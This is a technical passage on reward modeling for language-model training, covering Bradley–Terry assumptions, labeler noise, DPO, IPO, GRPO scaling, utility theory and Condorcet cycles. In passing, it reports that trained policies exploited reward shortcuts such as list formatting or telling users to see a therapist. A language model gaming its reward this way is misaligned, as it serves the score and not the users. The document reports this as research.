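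If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A must beat C about 69% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both comparisons, and under the model they multiply, so the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1.

More generally, write L(s, s′) for the log odds that labelers choose s over s′. Under the model, L(s, s′) is the difference between two scores, so for any three outputs the scores cancel:

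L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

This condition is also sufficient if every choice rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. We can pick any output s₀ and define R(s; p) as L(s, s₀). The condition then gives L(s, s′) = L(s, s₀) + L(s₀, s′) = R(s; p) − R(s′; p), as the model requires.

Suppose that A beats C only 60% of the time. The majority's preferences are still transitive, because a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The rates even satisfy a stronger condition called strong stochastic transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) defines this to mean that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. But the log odds around the three outputs sum to 0.41 rather than 0, so no set of scores matches all three rates.

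Rates like these could easily arise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a labeler who sometimes judges with full commitment and sometimes answers at random. If labelers judge carefully one time in five, always ranking A above B and B above C, and toss a coin otherwise, they choose the higher-ranked output 60% of the time for every pair, with 20% coming from careful judgments and 40% from coin tosses.

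If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time and A beats C 63% of the time, which gives the right order but gets all three rates wrong. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training always finds the scores whose implied choice rates have the smallest average KL divergence from the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. If the dataset has no comparisons between A and C, the scores fit the other two rates perfectly and predict that A beats C 69% of the time.

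Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the model holds by construction. A good generator always supplies the winning output, and a bad generator independently supplies the losing one. Suppose the good generator writes summary s₁ 60% of the time and s₂ otherwise, while the bad one writes s₁ 20% of the time and s₂ otherwise. Then s₁ beats s₂ in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of comparisons and loses to it in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. (In the rest, both write the same summary.) The odds are 6 to 1, which is the ratio of 0.6/0.2 to 0.4/0.8. A score therefore exists for any such dataset, but it measures how much more often the good generator writes an output than the bad one does. Because this holds even if no person compared the outputs, a good statistical fit alone is not evidence about human preferences.

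### How well the model fits human votes

Tang, Wang and Jin (*Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets of contests, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two language models' answers. They fitted the model and then checked whether extra information improved its predictions by more than chance, which should not happen if the model is true. For Chatbot Arena, the test rejected the model with a p-value of 0.001.

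In practice, however, the departure from the model mattered little. Tang and colleagues measured how well different methods predicted each vote before it happened, using a loss where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. Elo, the chess rating system, adjusts Bradley–Terry scores after every result and had a loss of 0.6607. A method that used each pair's own past record, and so could represent any pattern of wins, had a loss of 0.6619. With about 1.5 million votes, the test can detect a departure from the model that makes almost no difference to prediction.

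In Chatbot Arena, though, each score belongs to a whole language model and averages over many prompts and answers. A reward model scores single outputs, and a test at that level needs many more judgments of each pair than training data usually contain. Detecting the mismatch in the example with three rates of 60% would take about 600 judgments of each pair, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level.

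Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed more sensitive tests for comparison data in general. They write that researchers rarely check this kind of assumption and that violations are common, and they found substantial violations in real data. Language models now often stand in for human labelers, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports inconsistencies in the models' choices that random noise around a single set of scores cannot explain.

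Poor predictions can come from the network that computes the scores rather than from the Bradley–Terry model. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models built on ten language models to predict human choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. With only the text as input, no model reached 0.74. When they added four features, including the output's length and whether it was a refusal, the best result rose to 0.84. The improved models still gave each output a single score and used the same loss, so much of the original error came from how the networks processed the text, not from the Bradley–Terry assumption.

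### Easy to see is not the same as important

Even if the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly, the gaps in reward may not measure the strength of preferences. The model implies a large gap when labelers choose one output over another close to 100% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because ordinary comparisons can then show how strong preferences are without anyone asking. But labelers may also agree because a difference is easy to see.

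Suppose two medical answers differ only in that one has a glaring typo in its first line, and 95% of labelers choose the clean one. Two other answers differ only in that one recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. One labeler in five notices the error and chooses the correct answer, and the rest choose at random, so the correct answer wins 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted score gaps are 2.94 for the typo and 0.41 for the dose. A reward model that matches these choice rates perfectly penalizes the typo about seven times as much as the overdose, although every labeler who noticed both errors would consider the overdose worse.

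The derivation goes wrong here because it assumes that every judgment is equally noisy. A higher choice rate reliably means a larger gap only if the noise is the same for every pair. When the noise varies, a high rate can come from a small difference that labelers see clearly, and a low rate from a large difference that most of them miss. *MixDPO* (2026) makes this criticism of training methods that use a single fixed sensitivity for all comparisons, which assumes that every annotation is equally decisive regardless of the prompt or the labeler.

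The model can be extended with a sensitivity θ, so that the choice probability becomes σ(θd). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* does this for labelers, with θ = 1 for a fully committed labeler and θ = 0 for one who answers at random. A true gap of 1 then produces a choice rate of 73% for θ = 1, 62% for θ = 0.5 and 50% for θ = 0. If each labeler judges many pairs, their overlapping choices can help to separate θ from the gaps. This does not work for the dosage error, where the sensitivity would have to vary by pair. If every pair had its own sensitivity, any positive gap could produce any choice rate above one half, so the choices alone would no longer determine the gaps. Developers would need other evidence, such as experts who check the dose.

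### When everyone makes the same choice

If all labelers choose s over s′, the observed rate is 100%, but σ(d) is below 1 for every finite d. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, without ever reaching a minimum. Every labeler preferred the condolence letter with the missing comma restored, so the best-fitting gap is infinite even though the letters differ only by a comma.

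*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward gap between s and s′ is infinite, the best policy never writes s′, however large β is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference. Suppose the reference policy writes s and s′ equally often. Never writing s′ then incurs a KL penalty of 0.69β. A policy that writes s′ 1% of the time loses 1% of the gap in expected reward. Once the gap exceeds 69β, that loss is larger than 0.69β, and never writing s′ is better.

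A small group of labelers will often agree unanimously even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer s, there is a 33% chance that five labelers will all choose it. Most pairs have only one labeler, so their labels are always unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that standard training avoids the worst of this because, in practice, the reward model underfits its data, which keeps the gaps finite. They consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, has no separate reward model to underfit. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using β · log[π(s | p)/π_ref(s | p)] in place of the score, so when labelers unanimously prefer one response, it can reduce the other's probability to zero. But if underfitting keeps a reward model's gap finite, the size of that gap depends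 on when training stopped and how strongly developers regularized the network, as well as on the labelers.

They show that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, standard training maximizes the average log odds that the policy's output beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the KL penalty. On the log-odds scale, raising a choice rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth 2.31, while raising it from 50% to 60% is worth only 0.41. Their own proposal, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log odds with the choice rate, so the same two improvements are worth 0.009 and 0.1. A unanimous choice then counts as 1 rather than infinity, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

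In effect, IPO still gives each output a single score, its average win rate against the comparison policy. This score always exists, even when the three-output condition fails. In the example where all three rates are 60%, A scores 0.57, B 0.50 and C 0.43 if the comparison policy writes all three equally often and an output counts as winning half the time against itself. But IPO does not solve the problem with the overdose, because an average win rate also rewards differences that are easy to see. The experiments supporting IPO used small artificial choice problems, not language models.

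### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the use of a single score, but not the choice rates that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from it. They argue that a reward model exists to pick good outputs, so it only has to rank outputs in the same order as the true reward. This property, which they call order consistency, is enough for best-of-n selection.

They also replace the Bradley–Terry assumption about labelers with a weaker one. The labeler picks the truly better output with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the gap between the two outputs' true rewards and ξ can be any increasing function with values between 1/2 and 1. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases. The weaker assumption still requires that a true reward exists and that labelers are more accurate when the gap is larger. In the medical example, labelers are less accurate on the overdose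 than on the typo, even though the overdose has the larger gap, so the assumption fails where an error matters most.

Their formal guarantee is also demanding. It applies to a model that agrees with labelers' choices on at least 1 − δε of all comparisons, for small numbers δ and ε. If both are 0.05, the model must agree with labelers 99.75% of the time, and labelers must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. The model is then guaranteed to order at least about 75% of pairs correctly. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they were equally accurate on every pair, they were right about 84% of the time, and no model could agree with their choices more often than that.

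A simpler argument for the defense needs only the assumption that labelers are right more than half the time on a pair, since enough judgments of that pair will then reveal the better output. But reward models are seldom trained on repeated judgments of the same pair, and when the data compare only some pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit can get the order wrong even though ξ is increasing. Suppose four outputs have true rewards of 2 for A, 1.8 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, and labelers are right 60% of the time when the gap is 1 and 80% of the time when it is 1.8. If the data compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D, the fitted scores are 0 for D, 0.41 for C, 0.81 for A and 1.39 for B. These scores match all three observed rates but put B above A. The error is small because B is nearly as good as A, but it shows that whether the fit gets the order right depends on which pairs are compared. Tang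 and colleagues similarly warn that Elo can fail to rank players consistently under some ways of matching them, even when the underlying results are transitive.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the Bradley–Terry loss is needed in practice. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one output at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log odds serve as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They had each reward model pick the best of 500 outputs, then evaluated the picks with an existing reward model, which they treated as the true reward.

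The classifiers generally did better. The Bradley–Terry models beat them only when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong. Both kinds of model improved when trained on comparisons between outputs for different prompts, especially if outputs for the same prompt were very similar. Sun and colleagues attribute this to larger gaps in reward between outputs for different prompts, which make the better output easier to identify.

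The labels in these experiments came from the model that supplied the true reward, not from people. It chose the better output with probability σ(βΔ), where β here sets the labeler's accuracy, not the KL penalty. The simulated labelers therefore followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, apart from the unit of the score, and the classifiers still usually did better. This is good evidence that selecting the best output does not require the Bradley–Terry loss. But these labelers make most of their mistakes on close pairs and almost never miss a large difference, so the experiments could not show how either method handles an overdose that four in five labelers overlook.

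## What the size of a reward means

Training uses the distances between rewards as well as their order, because the objective J averages rewards over the outputs a policy might write.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, and a person prefers C to B and B to A. The rewards (0, 1, 2) represent this ranking, but so do (0, 1, 4) and (0, 1.9, 2). Compare a policy that always writes B with a policy that writes A or C with equal probability. With rewards (0, 1, 2), both have an expected reward of 1. With (0, 1, 4), the random policy has the higher expected reward, 2 compared with 1. With (0, 1.9, 2), always writing B has the higher expected reward, 1.9 compared with 1. A developer who knows only the ranking can't tell which policy the person would prefer.

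### When averaging is justified

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences justify averaging. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. For a single prompt, a policy is a lottery over outputs. The theorem has four axioms. Preferences between lotteries must be complete and transitive, just like preferences between outputs, and two further conditions must hold for all lotteries L, M and N:

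- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability q at which the person is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability q and N otherwise.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same other lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the person prefers.

If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, some reward function R ranks all lotteries correctly by expected reward. The function aR + b gives the same ranking for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. For example, cubing every reward keeps the order of the outputs but can reverse the order of two policies ranked by expected reward.

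The proof also shows how to measure R. If A has a reward of 0 and C has a reward of 1, the reward of B is the probability q at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability q and A otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a q exists. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) for A, B and C correspond to q = 0.5, (0, 1, 4) to q = 0.25, and (0, 1.9, 2) to q = 0.95.

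Continuity here concerns small changes in probability, whereas Debreu's condition concerned small changes in the alternatives themselves. Continuity in probability is therefore still needed when there are only countably many outputs, and a person who gives safety absolute priority violates it.

People often violate independence in laboratory experiments, most famously in the Allais paradox. Suppose a user would rather have B for certain than an 80% chance of C, but would rather have a 20% chance of C than a 25% chance of B. Each gamble gives A otherwise. If A has a reward of 0, the first preference requires R(B) > 0.8 R(C). The second requires 0.2 R(C) > 0.25 R(B), which means 0.8 R(C) > R(B), so no rewards can satisfy both preferences.

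Comparisons of single outputs don't test continuity or independence, no matter how many a developer collects. To find q, the developer would have to ask labelers whether they would rather use a model that always writes B or one that writes C 90% of the time and A the rest of the time.

When a model answers a million people, little gambling is involved, because a policy that writes A 10% of the time will almost certainly produce about 100,000 copies of it. To decide whether that is acceptable, the developer must still know how many people have to receive C instead of B to make up for one who receives A, and a ranking doesn't contain this information either.

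In practice, the distances usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, and they can be badly wrong for gambles. Suppose answer A has both the tenfold overdose and the typo from the earlier medical example, B has the correct dose and the typo, and C has the correct dose and no typo. With choice rates of 60% for B over A and 95% for C over B, the model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.41 and 3.35. A policy that writes C 13% of the time and the overdose answer A 87% of the time then has an expected reward of 0.44, which is higher than the 0.41 for a policy that always gives the correct dose with a typo.

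### What training does with the distances

The policy that maximizes J has an exact formula. For a prompt p, define

π*(s | p) = π_ref(s | p) · exp(R(s; p)/β) / Z(p)

where Z(p) is the sum of π_ref(s | p) · exp(R(s; p)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s; p) = β · log[π*(s | p)/π_ref(s | p)] + β · log Z(p)

If we substitute this for the reward in J, the terms with π_ref cancel, and for this prompt

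J(π) = β · log Z(p) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) credit the formula to earlier work and build their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), on it.

According to the formula, training multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by exp(d/β), where d is the gap between their rewards. With β = 1, the gap of 0.4 in Lapata's lecture multiplies the ratio of s₁'s probability to s₂'s by about 1.5, and the gap of 6.8 in Sharma's multiplies it by about 900. The table shows the best policies for the three sets of rewards, with β = 1 and a reference policy that produces A, B and C equally often.

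| Rewards for A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1, 4) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| (0, 1.9, 2) | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

These differences don't affect best-of-n selection. If the reference policy produces four outputs and the system returns the best, it returns C about 80% of the time with any of the three sets. Sun and colleagues consider the right order enough for this kind of selection. The right order would also be enough for training without a penalty if the policy could learn to write anything, because the best policy would then always write C. With a penalty, the distances between rewards matter because the policy has to trade reward against staying close to the reference.

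β also determines how closely the policy reflects disagreement among labelers. Suppose 60% of labelers choose s₁ over s₂, the rewards match this rate, and the reference policy produces both equally often. With β = 1, the best policy produces s₁ 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, and the best policy produces s₁ about 98% of the time.

### What choices can identify

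In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked how much of a reward function could be learned from unlimited data of different kinds. They studied agents that take many steps, but their results also cover the single-step case of one prompt and one output.

Labelers who always choose the output with the higher reward would make the same choices whether outputs A, B and C have rewards (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 4) or (0, 1.9, 2), so their choices reveal only the order of the rewards. If labelers make errors as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices also reveal how far apart the rewards are. They would choose C over B 73% of the time in the first case, 95% in the second and 52% in the third. Choices between lotteries reveal the reward up to the constants a and b in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

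Mistakes can make the data more informative, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data. They note that many other kinds of error would not reveal distances, and that real data are unlikely to fit the assumed form perfectly. The distances are therefore only as trustworthy as the assumption about errors. Even if that assumption is correct, it doesn't show that people would accept the gambles that are worth taking according to those distances.

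### A score of 3 on two prompts

Suppose a reward model gives the outputs for one prompt scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the outputs for another prompt scores of 3, 4 and 5. The best output for the first prompt and the worst output for the second both score 3. Comparisons within prompts can't determine the constant c(p) that is added to every score for a prompt, so these scores don't show that the two outputs are equally good or that the second prompt has better outputs.

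Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a constant for each prompt. Equivalent rewards lead to the same choice rates and best policy. In the formula for π*, adding c(p) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(p) by exp(c(p)/β), so the factor cancels.

DPO in effect picks one member of each class of equivalent rewards. Its implicit reward is β · log[π(s | p)/π_ref(s | p)], the member with Z(p) = 1. With β = 1 and equally likely reference outputs, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) both become (−1.31, −0.31, 0.69). On every prompt, this score shows how much more often the new policy writes an output than the reference did, but it doesn't measure the output's quality. If the reference policy already writes an excellent answer half the time, training can at most double that answer's probability, so its score can't exceed log 2, or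 0.69. An equally good answer to a harder question might become 100 times as likely as before and score 4.6.

Comparisons between outputs for different prompts could determine the constants. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues analyze, labelers can compare episodes with different starting points, and only one constant, shared by all episodes, remains unknown. But it isn't obvious what a labeler should judge in such a comparison. A perfect answer about the boiling point of water could count as better than a decent answer about chest pain because it leaves nothing to improve, or as worse because it matters less.

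Not knowing the scale of the rewards causes more trouble than not knowing a constant added to them. If every reward for a prompt doubles, exp(R/β) becomes exp(2R/β), which has the same effect as halving β for that prompt. The rewards (0, 1, 2) become (0, 2, 4), and with β = 1 the best policy's probability of writing C rises from 0.67 to 0.87.

Such differences in scale can come from the labelers. If their errors are half as large for recipes as for legal advice, the same true difference in quality produces twice the reward gap for recipes. Training then moves the policy further from the reference on recipes, even if the developer uses the same β for everything and considers legal advice more important.

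### Rescaling within a group

Some training methods remove the scale altogether. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and replaces each reward with

(R(s; p) − m)/d

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and d is their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, doesn't change if we add a constant to every reward for the prompt or multiply them all by a positive number.

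For a group that contains A, B and C once each, the rewards (0, 1, 2) give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The rewards (0, 1, 4) give −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so some information about relative distances remains. But (0, 0.01, 0.02) gives the same advantages as (0, 1, 2), although its rewards are nearly equal. In a group of two, the advantages show only the order, because the output with the higher reward always gets 1 and the other −1. Lapata's and Sharma's scores for the two earthquake summaries would then lead to identical updates.

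Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive what the method optimizes in the long run. With two outputs per group, it favors outputs that are likely to beat one from the previous version of the policy. With very large groups, it maximizes the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of rewards under that previous version. In the objective J, dividing rewards by d has the same effect as multiplying β by d, so the penalty would be weakest on prompts where the outputs differ least. (GRPO's own penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so the formula for π* doesn't apply to it exactly.)

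For questions with only two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun find that the better answer has at least a certain probability after training. With large groups, this minimum depends only on the penalty's weight, not on how much better the answer is.

Developers also use GRPO with reward models. Li, Fu and Guo (2026) did so in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, with eight outputs per prompt. They point out that reward models can give noticeably different scores to outputs of similar quality. If all eight outputs are equally good, the differences between their scores are noise, and dividing by d scales that noise to the size of a real difference on another prompt.

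Group size also matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, and calculates the balance between two answers that training settles on. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted that balance by up to 0.19, and the shift did not grow or shrink steadily with group size. Language models with 9 billion parameters, trained with groups of four and eight, settled within 0.01 of the predicted balance.

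When an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward already means the same thing on every prompt, and its average is the model's accuracy. Dividing by d makes training optimize something other than accuracy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with large groups, a small gain in success rate then counts in proportion to 1/√(w(1 − w)), where w is the current success rate. This weight is 2 for a problem that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

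On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, the division raises the calculated share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a small simulation, it also helped the model improve on the hardest problems, where Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, stalled. The extra weight may therefore be useful, but it comes from a formula rather than a judgment about which problems matter. With a learned reward model, the scale is uncertain even before the division, so it is harder to tell whether the division helps or hurts.

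### Asking how much better

Another option is to ask people for the distances. Whitfill and Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that developers need them because improving a model on one prompt can make it worse on another. When they followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss.

They prove that no training method that uses only data on which output is preferred can always find the most preferred model among those it could produce. Suppose a developer can correct a dangerous dose in the answer to one prompt or improve the wording of the answer to another, but not both. The data record only the preferred output for each prompt, so they are the same whether the developer cares mostly about the dose or mostly about the wording. Any given method therefore chooses the same model in both cases,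 and in one of them that model is the wrong one.

Whitfill and Slocum don't think the rate at which labelers choose one output over another reliably shows how much better it is, because labelers can agree as readily about correcting a typo as about correcting a dosage that would cause an overdose.

Their alternative is to ask labelers how much they would pay to replace one output with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments and divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, so that generous labelers would not count for more. In one comparison, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was worth 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the difference was worth 0.13. Stating an amount took labelers roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better output.

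Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, and used each to predict new amounts. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. They take this as evidence that the amounts contain information about strength of preference that the Bradley–Terry model misses. But some of the advantage may come from units, since only that model was trained on amounts in the same units as the test. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers.

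Their other argument against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. They observe that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model assumes this distribution for labelers' errors, not for the true differences between outputs.

Money gives the scores a common unit across prompts, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are still needed. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the axioms hold for preferences between language models and that each extra dollar is worth the same. Someone who has A and would pay twice as much to get C as to get B may not be indifferent between B and an equal chance of A or C. Labelers also only said what they would pay.

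### Choosing a transformation

Developers can also keep using ordinary comparison data but choose a different scale for the reward. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask which increasing transformation of the reward suits the goal of training.

They call an output good if a labeler would choose it over a reference output s₀ for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(R(s; p) − R(s₀; p)). They want a policy that writes what the reference policy would write, given that the output is good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(s | p) times the probability that s is good. The formula for π* gives exactly this policy, with β = 1, if the reward is

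u(s; p) = log σ(R(s; p) − R(s₀; p))

For other values of β, the probability of being good appears to the power 1/β.

The new reward u rises almost as fast as R for outputs well below the reference output and levels off for outputs above it. Suppose labelers choose one output over s₀ 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training with the original rewards multiplies the second output's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training with u multiplies it by only 1.01. In the earlier example, with B as the reference output, raising C's original reward from 2 to 4 increases its probability from 0.49 to 0.55 when training uses u, compared with 0.67 to 0.94 when it uses the original rewards.

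Subtracting R(s₀; p) is essential because the constant c(p) no longer cancels after a nonlinear transformation. Without the subtraction, the rewards (0, 1, 2) give C a probability of 0.42. The equivalent rewards (5, 6, 7) give it a probability of 0.33, so training has almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using small reward models and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. For harmlessness, the reference outputs were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting policy's outputs. At every distance from the starting policy, training with u gave better results than training with R, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Policies trained with u also relied less on shortcuts that raised the reward,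 such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to see a therapist. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller one's errors, but the prompted model's agreement makes this less worrying.

They also tried each half of the transformation separately on the helpfulness data. Subtracting the reference reward alone made no difference, as the formula for π* predicts. Applying log σ without the subtraction did worse than using the original rewards.

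## Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people prefer output A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences aren't transitive, so no score can represent them. The first two require R(A; p) > R(B; p) and R(B; p) > R(C; p), which together imply R(A; p) > R(C; p), but the third requires R(C; p) > R(A; p).

Circular preferences can come from one person, or from a group whose members each have a consistent ranking. The evidence for the two cases is quite different.

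### One person's cycles

Imagine a labeler comparing three medical answers. A is the clearest but the least complete, C is the most complete but the least clear, and B is in between on both. The labeler picks the clearer answer unless the other one is much more complete. The labeler therefore picks A over B and B over C, because the gaps in completeness are small, but picks C over A, because that gap is large. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

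In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles designed to bring out this pattern. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, so people could hardly see the difference between neighboring gambles and tended to pick the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles was obvious, and many people picked the better odds. Eight people chose 20 times between each pair, and for several of them the more frequent choices formed a cycle. But Tversky had selected these eight from 18 volunteers because they had shown signs of the pattern in a first session, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

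Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined his data and data from more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They pointed out that a person can have a consistent ranking at every moment and still change it over time. Suppose someone's ranking on any occasion is equally likely to be A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. This person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, without ever holding a circular preference.

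Changing rankings cannot explain every circular set of choice rates. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so a mixture of rankings can produce choice rates that add up to at most 200%. Three rates of two-thirds are within this limit, but three rates of 80% add up to 240%, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with mixtures of rankings, so the evidence that individuals have circular preferences is weaker than it once seemed. The problem remains for a reward model, because it learns from the choice rates, and those can run in a circle whether or not individuals' preferences do.

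### Cycles from consistent people

In the 1780s, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered that a group's majority preferences can be circular even if no member's are. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and the model could write a funny one (A), a sentimental one (B) or a very short one (C). From best to worst, one third of people rank them ABC, one third BCA, and one third CAB. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B (the first and third groups), two thirds prefer B to C (the first and second), and two thirds prefer C to A (the second and third).

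If labelers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal. Each toast wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so the effects on its score cancel. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of log 2, or 0.693 using the natural logarithm. A model that predicted the true rates would have a loss of 0.636. Using a single score therefore adds about 0.057 to the loss per comparison, which more training can't reduce.

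Equal scores do no harm, because the best policy is then the reference policy, but slightly unequal groups can cause a problem. If the first group has 34% of people and the others 33% each, the scores are about 0.013 for A, 0 for B and −0.013 for C. With β = 1, training barely changes the policy. With β = 0.01 and a reference policy that writes all three equally often, the best policy writes A 75% of the time. With no penalty, it always writes A, even though 66% of people prefer C to A.

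Part of the problem lies in the preferences themselves, because whichever of the three toasts a model writes, about two thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative. The score also hides the problem, because three equal scores could mean either that everyone finds the toasts equally good or that people disagree strongly and their disagreements cancel out.

### How likely is a cycle?

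Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, asked when a score can reproduce every majority preference, meaning that R(s; p) > R(s′; p) whenever more than half of people prefer s to s′. This is a much weaker requirement than matching the choice rates. They show that, with finitely many outputs and no exact ties between pairs, such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

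We have seen why a cycle rules out a score. Conversely, if there is no cycle, we can construct a score. Some output must beat all the others, because if every output lost to another, we could keep moving from an output to one that beats it. With finitely many outputs, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We give the unbeaten output the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

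It is also enough to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle includes three outputs that form a cycle themselves. Suppose a longer cycle begins with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, we can leave out B to get a shorter cycle, and repeat the argument until we find a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues then prove that, with at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n outputs is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂. They prove this first for labelers whose rankings are completely random. With three such labelers, any three outputs form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty outputs can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. For 300 outputs, the same argument gives 99.7%.

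Yet the expected share of triples that form a cycle is 1/18 however many outputs there are. A cycle becomes nearly certain as outputs are added only because there are more triples in which one can occur. Three hundred outputs make 44,850 pairs, and a reward model that got the majority preference right on all but one of them would still fail the test that Liu and colleagues set. So we can infer little from the theorem about how many comparisons a reward model gets wrong.

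The more general result uses the Luce model, in which some outputs are better than others. Each output i has a weight λᵢ, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining outputs with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem assumes all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, and its constants depend on those limits and the number of labelers.

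These cycles come from the small number of labelers. Liu and colleagues show that drawing a ranking from the Luce model is equivalent to giving each output i an independent waiting time, exponentially distributed with rate λᵢ, and ranking the outputs from shortest wait to longest. Output i comes before output j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which equals σ(log λᵢ − log λⱼ). An unlimited population of labelers who rank this way therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with R = log λ, and has no cycles.

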